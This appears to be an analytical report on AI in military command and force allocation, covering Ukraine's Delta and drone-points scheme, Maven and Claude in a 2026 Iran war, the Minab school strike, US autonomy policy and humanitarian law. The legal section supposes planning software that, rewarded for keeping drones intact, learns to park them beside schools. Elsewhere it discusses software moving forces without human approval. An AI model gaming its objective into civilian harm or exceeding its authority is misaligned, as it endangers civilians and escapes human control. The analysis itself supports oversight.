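The pilots near Lyptsi shared a video feed for one attack, whereas Delta, Ukraine's command software, gives the whole military a common picture of the battle. Delta began as a digital map and now runs in the cloud, according to *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025). A platform called Vezha processes drone video so that analysts can identify what it shows. A program called Avengers searches thousands of video streams at once for enemy equipment. Officers see the results as markers on a map and can request a strike through a targeting module. In a NATO exercise in July 2024, Delta worked with 15 other command systems from ten countries.

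Different headquarters use different parts of the battlefield picture. In a scene that may be a composite, Matei and Reed describe a brigade intelligence officer near Bakhmut who sees one important alert, that an armoured column has halted three kilometres to the north, and requests a strike. Meanwhile, analysts at higher headquarters notice vehicles massing in ravines, probably for an attack on the flank. Large amounts of data travel up the chain of command and short, relevant guidance comes back down, an imbalance that Matei and Reed consider desirable. But they warn that seeing so much can tempt senior commanders to interfere in every tactical decision.

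A shared map lets a headquarters compare sectors before it moves forces, as long as the display shows the age of each report.

In this account, Delta's software detects and sorts, while people request strikes and reposition their units. All the Ukrainian drone makers that Military Times interviewed in 2026 also said they left the final decision to strike to a human operator.

### Points for confirmed hits

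Ukrainian drone units can also earn equipment through a government programme called Army of Drones Bonus, better known as e-points. A unit uploads footage of a hit and, once officials have checked it, receives points to spend on drones and other equipment in an online marketplace, Brave1 Market. Crews can therefore choose the models that work for them instead of waiting for whatever a central depot sends.

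The government sets the number of points for each result. In spring 2025, destroying a tank earned 40 points, damaging one earned 20, and killing a soldier earned 6. Units could exchange 43 points for a heavy Vampire bomber drone. Later that year, the reward for killing a soldier rose to 12, and a unit that used a drone to take a prisoner could earn 120.

Changing these values can redirect effort along the whole front without any orders. Suppose a crew can destroy a tank on one flight in ten or kill a soldier on one flight in two. If a tank is worth 40 points and a soldier 6, hunting tanks earns an average of 4 points per flight and hunting soldiers earns 3. If the reward for a soldier rises to 12, hunting soldiers earns 6, and the crew has a reason to switch. The two options earn the same when a soldier is worth 8 points. Changing the reward is the same as changing the value $v_j$ of a task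 in the assignment formula used for autonomous groups, except that the crews work out the new assignment themselves.

Mykhailo Fedorov, who launched the scheme as Ukraine's digital minister, said in 2025 that an earlier increase, from two points to six, had within a month doubled the number of Russian soldiers killed. The incentive probably had an effect, but the number of Russian infantry attacks also varies from month to month, and a higher reward gives units more reason to film and report every kill.

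The scheme directs equipment to crews that use it well and gives the government many verified results, but it favours results that a camera can record. A drone that keeps a supply column off a road all night may matter more than one that damages a truck, yet leave no footage to upload. Some soldiers have complained that units compete for credit for the same hit or attack vehicles that are already disabled. The government has since extended the rewards to reconnaissance and to deliveries by ground robots, which corrects part of the bias.

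Points also move equipment between sectors. Of two equally skilled units, the one facing the main Russian attack will find more targets, earn more points and buy more drones. This is often where the drones should go, but the scheme reinforces whichever sector produces results, as Ludendorff did in 1918, and a quiet sector that the army must hold may receive little. A unit held in reserve earns no points, so its commander has a reason to want it committed.

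Headquarters still decides where each unit goes, what it must hold, when it attacks and whether it is in reserve. It can also send equipment to units that have earned no points. The points scheme mainly influences which targets within reach a crew attacks and what the crew can buy afterwards. A crew cannot use points to buy a transfer to another sector or help from a brigade. A commander can order a crew to watch a road instead of attacking a tank, but the crew then misses the points it could have earned for hitting the tank.

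A single list of target rewards for the whole front can't reflect local needs. Officials can raise the reward for all jammers, but they would need to add local rewards to prioritize one jammer at one river on a particular night. The scheme uses incentives to influence human crews, who still choose the targets, so it is not autonomous allocation. It would come much closer if a ministry connected the same list to autonomous formations, which would follow a badly chosen reward more consistently than people do.

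### What Maven did in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners used Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's language model Claude. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time.

The process has six steps, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), which follows an account by the journalist Shashank Joshi. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places forces must not strike, such as schools. A specialist matches each target with available munitions, and a lawyer explains the consequences of a strike. The plans staff turn the database into a war plan, which the operations staff turn into orders for air units.

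Maven's core functions in this process are generating targets, matching them with munitions and assessing the damage. Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, was already feeding it data from 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS. An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could carry out a given strike, and a user picks one and orders the attack.

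Maven's role includes some force allocation. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that Maven identified the unit best placed to strike each target. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven also generated courses of action for the strike units, covering directions of attack and munitions. A course of action here is a plan for one attack. Planners arrange the attacks into a campaign in a later step, which produces the war plan.

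Reports disagree about Claude's role. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used it for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battle scenarios, according to *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). The Washington Post, as summarised by Hvylya, reported that Maven and Claude together suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by strategic importance. Defense One considers Claude an add-on that helped other modules work together and did not itself recommend targets. The parts of Maven that combine data and assess damage are older than any language model, which supports Defense One's view, but an interface that summarises a target list can still influence what a planner notices.

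If the ranking by strategic importance worked as reported, it mattered more to the campaign than the choice of aircraft. Aircraft go first to the targets at the top of the list, so whoever defines strategic importance partly decides the allocation. The published accounts don't explain who defined it or how.

### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

Official figures show how fast the campaign moved.

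| Time since the start of the war | Targets struck | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1,000 | Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) |
| 13 days | About 6,000 | CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) |
| 29 days | More than 11,000 | CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) |
| 38 days | More than 13,000 | Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026) |

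In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, credits Maven and Claude with making "over 13,000 strikes" possible. The official total counts targets, and one target may need several strikes. The daily average fell from about 460 in the first 13 days to just over 300 in the next 16 and about 220 in the last nine.

It is unclear how much of this speed came from AI. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the opening of the campaign as nearly double the scale of the 2003 assault on Iraq, which American forces carried out without Maven. The clearest measured gain is in the number of staff needed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more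 than 2,000 from the Iraq invasion.

About 4,000 of the targets in Iran were dynamic, meaning they appeared when aircraft were already in the air. On average, one appeared every 14 minutes for 38 days. Each may have required someone to redirect an aircraft from another task, so these decisions resemble the small reassignments inside an autonomous formation. A quick list of available aircraft is most useful for decisions of this kind.

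### What commanders said about human decisions

Cooper said on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and when, according to DefenseScoop. In April he told reporters that his teams used AI every day to sift information and decide faster, and that humans were always in the loop. The transcript is in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026).

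These statements are about strikes and don't cover who decided how much of the air effort each part of Iran should receive, or how often officers rejected the software's proposals. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 20 officers had divided them equally and started from nothing, each would have had 29 minutes per target. The real figure could be higher, because planners can prepare targets long before a war, or much lower. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

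### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit an elementary school and a pharmacy next to it in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Other published totals reach 175.

A preliminary military investigation found the United States responsible for the deadly strike on an Iranian school. The school building had once been part of the neighboring Iranian base, which American forces were attacking that day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Central Command officers created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was an unlikely cause and blamed human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who agreed.

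Later reports complicate this explanation. An analyst had recorded changes at the site years before the strike, but the note did not reach the people choosing targets because their systems were not connected, according to The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The target-development platform contained such warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

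A Bloomberg investigation in September attributed a larger role to AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises it in a newsletter openly hostile to the administration. The officials Bloomberg cited named old intelligence and staff cuts as causes, as well as overreliance on AI, so the headline goes too far. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not for Minab. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. It later added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

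CNN's sources say people ignored alerts, while Bloomberg's say an alert never came. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different programs or checks. The Pentagon's full report might settle the matter, but the Pentagon had not released it as of 26 November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

Human error and reliance on AI are compatible explanations, since staff who expect software to catch old data may not check it themselves. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up errors that come from unchallenged assumptions. He said militaries don't get tools to prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

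### Who moved the forces

After a ceasefire in early April, President Trump ordered American forces to shift from bombing Iran to blockading its ports, the largest publicly documented redirection of those forces in the war. Central Command began enforcing the blockade on 13 April under Cooper, with more than 10,000 personnel, over a dozen ships and dozens of aircraft. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained the operation to reporters on a map taken from the military's common operating picture, according to Iran Watch. Software may well have helped with the planning.

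Hitting targets quickly did not settle the war. On 8 April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said American forces had achieved every objective. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory, and that targeting systems do not address whether more strikes lead to success.

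None of these accounts of the two wars describes software committing a reserve or moving ships, squadrons or brigades between sectors on its own authority. In Small Wars Journal, Lacey imagines a future war in which software agents shift forces from other regions to the Taiwan Strait or abandon the fight there. In the Iran war, the closest documented step is Maven's ranking of the aircraft available for a strike, after which a user gives the order.

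Secrecy limits what can be concluded from the lack of such reports. The Pentagon and Palantir both declined to discuss with Al-Monitor (2026) how Maven performed in the war. Data on how often officers changed or rejected the recommended aircraft and targets would be more informative than further assurances that humans were in the loop, especially for the 4,000 dynamic targets, where officers had the least time to think.

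## Military doctrine, policy and organisation

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy covers weapons. It would not apply to software that only decides where units go, even if an American headquarters let that software move a brigade between sectors without human approval.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. An official quoted in a department news report called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

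The directive does not define that phrase. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the environment. A commander can therefore exercise judgment by setting limits hours before an attack, as well as during it. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request input from an operator.

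The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research must also approve it at the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. They check, among other things, that testing accounts for enemy countermeasures and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The deputy secretary can waive the process in cases of urgent military need.

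Semi-autonomous weapons need no such review. Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles are also exempt. Non-lethal systems that act on equipment without physical force are exempt too, which probably covers many jammers.

The attack drones of the hypothetical northern formation would need the full review because their limits let them attack armoured vehicles as a class. Under the directive, an operator who approves a class of targets has not selected a specific group. If the enemy disguised its tanks with tyres and engineers retrained the drones' software to recognise them, the new version might need another review, because the earlier approval may not cover a weapon after a substantial change in its algorithms or in the countermeasures its designers expect.

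Outsiders can't judge how strictly the officials apply these rules. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment to DefenseScoop (2023) on the review of any particular weapon.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, mines, and all autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Software in a weapon may also find possible targets, rank those an operator has selected and time the shots without triggering the senior review, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

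| System in the corps | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Attack drones that choose among armoured vehicles | Yes, twice |
| Unarmed scouts and relay aircraft | No, because they are unarmed |
| Supervised guns that shoot down missiles aimed at headquarters | No, because local defence is exempt |
| Software that ranks targets for an officer to choose from | No, because a person selects the target |
| Software that recommends sending the brigade south | No, because it isn't a weapon |
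| Software that sends the brigade south without asking | No, because it isn't a weapon |

The last two entries are the same, although a human decides in only one of the cases. Under this policy, a program that removes a sector's only reserve therefore needs no signatures from senior officials, even though a single drone that chooses which tank to attack needs six.

The Pentagon's AI principles, adopted in 2020 and reproduced in the directive, do apply to planning software. They require that people remain responsible for AI, and that relevant staff understand how it works and can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. But they do not identify any allocation decision that a person must make. The directive comes closest to the operational level where it requires combatant commanders to integrate autonomous weapons into mission planning "as appropriate".

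CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive already defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, so the definition should include software that selects targets and directs weapons at them. This would close a gap, because a program that assigns a hundred simple drones to a hundred targets makes the important choices even if each drone only flies to its coordinates.

The proposed definition would still not cover the decision about the brigade, because sending a unit to a sector is not selecting a target. CSIS also describes the scope more broadly, as any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That description would cover the brigade software, but probably also a program that schedules fuel trucks. Allocation software seems to need its own criterion, such as whether it can take forces away from a sector without a human order.

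### The orders and disputes of 2026

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that frontier AI is "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

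The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over who may limit the use of AI in weapons, but did not address how far AI may shape the allocation of forces. Neither of Anthropic's two objections concerned campaign planning. During the dispute, its model Claude was helping American staffs in the war with Iran, although accounts differ on how much.

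On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so a program cannot be part of it, although a program can still write the recommendation that every individual in the chain approves.

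Other parts of the memorandum apply to more than weapons. They require all AI that national security agencies adopt to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor its operation and results and correct it. They also order a separate policy on AI in national security systems and standard methods for testing those systems. These provisions could matter more for planning software than the weapons directive does.

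The memorandum's clause holding commanders accountable refers mainly to obligations on free speech, bias, surveillance and privacy. It does not mention a commander who loses a campaign by following a bad force allocation. The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations describes the memorandum more broadly, as placing accountability for AI in the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators.

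Concern in Congress was partly about the deadline. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Gallego of Arizona (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by weapons or by targeting recommendations. He warned that enemies might manipulate hastily fielded systems to provoke such incidents, and that American forces could lose access to foreign bases as a result.

The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have released a new directive by early December, although it may have completed one without announcing it. The 2023 text is therefore still the best public guide to American policy.

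### The 2027 defence bill

Congress began writing its own rules in June, in the annual bill that authorises military spending and sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would put the directive's review process into law and add detail to the vague standard of human judgment. According to Liang, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A central repository would collect failures and near misses, and no AI could decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

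If the corps also kept similar records for its planning software, an investigator could find out whether the software recommended going south because of a false report or because it gave the north a low value. The draft also orders a study of whether AI weakens essential military skills, which would provide some of the missing evidence on whether officers can check plans. But the Pentagon's testing office would have to enforce much of the framework, and the administration proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

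The House committee's shorter draft required the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but let it decide the details. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's version was still the committee's draft (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) followed on 8 December, when it was still a bill. It includes a provision on a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. It also calls for a plan and report on "drone-centric reconnaissance and security formations" and has a section on how autonomously uncrewed surface vessels must be able to operate. Committee proposals often change or disappear in negotiations between the chambers, so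 the Senate's June framework is better evidence of what some lawmakers want than of what the law will require.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Some combatant commands cover a region and others a function, such as transport. The new one would have what Hegseth called "service-like authorities" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). These are powers that normally belong to the Army, Navy and other services, which recruit, train and equip forces.

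The Project Agincourt team is preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the team's memo of 30 November, which sets a target of initial capability by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon was to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress. Without legislation, according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate powers the department already has, which would probably produce a weaker organisation.

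The command's approved mission is mostly about supply. It is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and deliver lasting combat power. It is also meant to win the "cost exchange" by destroying things that cost the enemy more than the drones cost the United States. That is a sensible goal for buying drones but would be a poor one for allocating them. At a river crossing, a cheap boat carrying bridge sections may be the most important target, but a program that scored targets by price would send its drones after an expensive radar instead.

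The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed a similar body in June, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command. Liang describes the draft as mandating the command, whereas the committee refers to "permitting" it in its own summary. The command would have special powers over testing and limited powers to buy equipment, according to DefenseScoop (2026). A committee staffer told Breaking Defense (2026) that the services would eventually take over raising uncrewed forces.

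### Who would decide where the machines fight

Supplying a force and deciding where it fights are separate powers under American law, and the planned command would not change that by itself.

| Power | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Approve an autonomous weapon for development and fielding | Three senior Pentagon officials at each stage |
| Buy the machines and train their units | Mainly the services; also the new command, if it gets the authority |
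| Move forces between theatres | The defense secretary, under the president |
| Decide what forces do within a theatre | The combatant commander for that region |
| Send the reserve brigade north or south | The corps commander, within orders from above |

The robotics command proposed in the Senate draft has a precedent in Special Operations Command, which trains and equips special forces and has its own budget for their particular needs. Regional commanders normally direct those forces once they are in a theatre. The draft seems to follow this model, since it would have the robotics command employ forces "through other combatant commands".

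That phrase could lead to a dispute. Suppose the new command supplies the corps's sixty attack drones and later wants twenty of them for another theatre. If the regional commander controls everything in the region, the new command has to ask the defense secretary to move them. If the new command keeps some authority over the drones it supplies, two four-star officers can claim the same twenty aircraft during a battle. Congress could avoid this by stating that autonomous forces pass fully to the regional commander on arrival and that only the secretary can take them back.

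A software supplier can also influence a battle without any authority over it, because it sets the software's defaults, such as what a formation does when it loses contact. The regional commander's staff should therefore approve those defaults before a formation enters the theatre, much as it approves rules of engagement.

Control over purchasing is also shifting inside the Pentagon. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July Hegseth created a single portfolio manager for uncrewed systems, who answers directly to the department's leadership. According to CSIS, the 2027 budget request included roughly $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which was set up in late 2025 with $225 million. Spending on this scale will give regional headquarters far more uncrewed systems to allocate.

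### Doctrine for autonomous formations

Doctrine for whole formations of machines is at an early stage. The U.S. Army's manuals on command, reserves and mission orders are written for human subordinates, even where newer editions advise units to send uncrewed systems ahead of soldiers. The provision on drone-centric formations in the December defence bill calls for a plan and a report, which suggests that Congress does not think the concept is ready.

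Responsibility for writing the doctrine is also divided. Directive 3000.09 makes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs responsible for joint doctrine on autonomous weapons and the services responsible for their own tactics and training. The Senate draft would also make the robotics command responsible for developing doctrine. The people who would have to apply the doctrine are only starting to get a career path; the Project Agincourt memo called for guidance to the services on robotics career fields by 4 December.

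Some basic doctrine is missing. When one commander hands a drone formation to another, the formation keeps its settings, whereas a human battalion's officers would bring their understanding of the plan. The new commander therefore needs a procedure for reading and reapproving those settings. Neighbouring units also need to know what a formation will do when it stops communicating.

### Will shared data end mission command?

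Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, asked whether automation would end *Auftragstaktik*, the Prussian tradition behind mission command. They worry that better data and faster machines will lead senior commanders to make decisions they would otherwise delegate. Commanders once had to delegate partly because reports reached them late and the officer on the spot knew more. A general who has the same live video as a company commander, and software that suggests the next move, has less reason to leave the decision to that commander.

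Ukraine and Russia offer some evidence for the opposite view. According to CSIS, volunteers started Ukraine's Delta software in 2016 to help soldiers in the Donbas. Delta grew by meeting the needs of ground units and was not built to let a commander micromanage the whole force. Glaz/Groza, the software used by Russian drone units, developed in much the same way, while Moscow largely set aside a centralised system it had worked on for twenty years.

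This history shows that shared data can help junior officers act for themselves, but senior officers may still interfere. Once Delta's pictures reach a higher headquarters, a general could use them to direct a platoon, whatever the software's origins. Matei and Reed, who admire the system, warned of the temptation to do this.

The American approach carries more of this risk because it starts at the top. CSIS criticises the Pentagon for starting with a grand concept for connecting all its forces and then spending years pushing it toward the users. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary made Maven the backbone of that effort, yet the services still build their own systems alongside it. This fragmentation makes it harder for one general to control everything, but also for a headquarters to compare sectors before it moves a reserve.

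Jamming limits centralisation more reliably than any doctrine manual does. If the link works in the centre but is jammed in the north, a corps commander could direct every drone in the centre but could not direct forces in the north. Officers who have rarely had to decide for themselves may then have to do so without support. Commanders could reduce this risk by leaving local decisions to subordinates even on quiet days, when taking over would be easy.

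Headquarters can also centralise control through settings instead of orders. Ukraine did this with its points for confirmed hits, and a single list of target values for all autonomous formations would have the same effect. Hegseth has promised to move decisions and money closer to frontline units, but he was describing how the new command would buy and improve equipment. A colonel who can choose which drones to buy but cannot set their target values has only part of the freedom that mission command promises.

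### Britain, Australia, China and NATO

British policy is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers AI throughout defence, including planning software as well as weapons. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets the principles, including clear human responsibility, and its 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, tells organisations how to apply them. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean live supervision or limits set beforehand. This phrase is about as vague as the American one, and neither British document requires a person to make the decision to commit a reserve.

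Australia describes human control as exercised in layers by many people. Its 2019 paper on a "system of control", submitted to the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, covers a weapon's whole life, from design and legal review through training to planning an operation. This approach fits the operational level better than a rule about the moment of attack, because it treats the choice of mission and area as part of control. Its weakness is that people in each layer may rely on those in the others. An engineer can assume the commander will set tight limits, while the commander assumes the engineer has made the system safe.

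China's public position on autonomous weapons is strictly worded but covers few systems. In a 2022 working paper for the same United Nations process, it listed five features of unacceptable autonomous weapons, including that humans cannot stop them and that they learn to exceed human expectations. A weapon that humans can switch off could fall outside that description, and planning software does fall outside it. China has not published a detailed counterpart to Directive 3000.09, and its diplomatic statements give little information about who makes decisions inside its headquarters.

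The Chinese armed forces may have a particular reason to want such software. Dennis Blasko, a retired American officer who studies them, described in 2019 how the Chinese military press criticises some commanders for being unable to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Software could help those officers or let their superiors bypass them. Party committees also share in major military decisions, so several people may review a recommendation to move a brigade, which adds scrutiny but can leave nobody clearly responsible.

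In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for responsible AI, including human responsibility, traceability and the ability to switch a system off. They apply to planning tools as well as weapons. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs its military operations. NATO members keep full command of their own forces and transfer only part of that authority to a NATO commander. They may also restrict where their troops go or what they do. If the corps's reserve brigade belonged to a country that allowed it to fight only in the centre and the south, the software would have to exclude the northern option until that government agreed to it.

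## What the law requires of commanders

A defence secretary can waive a directive on autonomous weapons, but commanders must always follow international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Its most detailed rules on protecting civilians are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977. The protocol predates planning software by decades, but it covers troop movements as well as the firing of weapons, so it applies when the reserve brigade moves, even before anyone opens fire.

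### Moving a reserve and attacking with it

The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Driving the brigade south is therefore usually a military operation but not an attack. Military operations are a broader category that, according to the Red Cross commentary on the protocol, includes "movements, manoeuvres and other activities whatsoever" carried out with a view to combat.

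Article 57(1) requires that "constant care shall be taken to spare the civilian population" in all military operations. Article 57(2) adds precautions for attacks. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise harm to civilians. Under the principle of proportionality, they must also refrain from the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

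Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that constant care is a duty in its own right, because its wording covers more than attacks. Many readers treat it only as a statement of good intentions. Quéguiner acknowledges that the treaty article's title mentions only precautions in attack, but his reading is still the better one, since the drafters switched from "military operations" to "attacks" in the next paragraph, presumably on purpose.

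In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition gave up a plan for an amphibious assault on Kuwait City, partly because fighting in the city would have killed many civilians. Quéguiner considers this kind of care relevant to decisions about where an army advances and where it stations its forces. Planning software that recommends a sector for a brigade therefore needs data on where civilians are. If its map shows only roads, fuel and enemy units, the commander has to get the civilian data from another source.

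Allocation also affects which precautions are feasible later. Quéguiner argues, against most of the legal literature, that armies must use the precise weapons they own when practically possible, although no state has to buy them. If the corps sends all its precise drones south, the commander in the north may have only unguided artillery to use against a gun beside a block of flats. The headquarters should therefore consider this risk before it moves the drones.

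To limit the harm from enemy attacks, Article 58 requires each side to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. A parked drone formation is a military objective, and a computer centre may be one too. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Frequently asked questions* explains that a technology company's infrastructure can lose its protection if it contributes effectively to military action. A corps that runs its planning software in a commercial data centre in a city could make the building a target.

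Software could also cause violations of these rules that no planner intended. If a program is rewarded for keeping drones intact and the enemy avoids shelling schools, the program may learn to park drones beside schools. Article 51(7) prohibits using the presence of civilians to shield forces, and a staff that noticed the pattern and left it in place would have trouble arguing that the violation was unintentional.

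### Countries outside the protocol

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the protocol, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. The protocol therefore did not bind the United States, Israel or Iran as a treaty during their war in 2026.

Customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider them legally binding, did apply. The Red Cross study of customary law lists constant care as Rule 15, and Quéguiner describes proportionality as part of both treaty and custom. The United States has criticised the Red Cross study's methods, but an American government lawyer said in 1987 that the country supported taking all practicable precautions for civilians "in the conduct of military operations", which is close to Article 57(1). The main disagreements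 are about how much the rules require.

The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, is a separate treaty. The United States, Russia, China, Israel and Iran are not parties, but Ukraine joined in 2025. The court can try nationals of a non-party for crimes committed on a party's territory.

### Autonomous reserves in a town

Suppose the corps commander lets planning software reposition twenty of the reserve's attack drones overnight, and lets the drones attack armoured vehicles until 06:00. The permitted area includes a town that the staff believes is empty.

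| Time | Event | Main legal duties |
|---|---|---|
| 20:00 | The commander signs the authorisation, after a lawyer has estimated the risk to civilians for an empty town | Verification, choice of weapons, proportionality |
| 01:30 | The software moves the drones into the town because it is close to the river | Constant care; keeping forces away from civilians where feasible |
| 02:15 | Three hundred people fleeing the river villages reach the town, and a scout aircraft films them | Updating the information; suspending attacks if necessary |
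| 03:40 | The drones hit two armoured vehicles beside a block of flats and kill nine civilians | Distinction between civilians and military targets, proportionality |

A planner's legal duties fall on people, even though the software chose the town. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, states that "it is not the system itself that must comply with the law". The planners here are the people who drew the area, chose the target classes and set the values that led the software to choose the town. An intelligence officer who carelessly reported that the town was empty may also be responsible. Quéguiner writes that each link in a chain of decisions has its own level of liability.

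It is harder to say who decided on the attack. It was probably the commander, since no human made a choice after 20:00. But at 20:00 the vehicles had not appeared and the drones were somewhere else. The commander had in effect decided on every attack that the authorisation allowed, and should have considered the worst place the software could send the drones. If that was too much to assess, the authorisation was too broad.

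The only assessment of proportionality also took place at 20:00. The legal test is the harm that a reasonable commander would have expected then, so nine deaths don't prove that the authorisation was unlawful. But Quéguiner notes that the attacker has to update the information when time passes between the plan and the attack. Article 57(2)(b) also requires cancelling or suspending an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

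If the duty officer saw the film at 02:15, there were 85 minutes to act. NATO needed less time in April 1999, when its planners began to doubt that a convoy they had been bombing in Yugoslavia was military. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and cancelled all attacks when its crew reported civilian vehicles. Quéguiner adds that the planners could still be liable because they should have had doubts before the first bombs fell.

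If only the software received the film, the danger may not have become apparent to anyone. A commander should not benefit from an arrangement that keeps such information from people, and the duty of constant care is a good argument against building one. The software could at least have sent an alert when its scout filmed a crowd.

If jamming had cut the link, nobody could have cancelled the attack. Its lawfulness would then depend largely on whether it was reasonable at 20:00 to authorise the drones for ten hours over a town to which people might return. Under the earlier assumption that the facts have a 10 percent chance of changing each hour, the chance that they still held at 03:40 was about 45 percent. It is hard to reconcile constant care with an authorisation that is more likely than not to be out of date when the drones use it.

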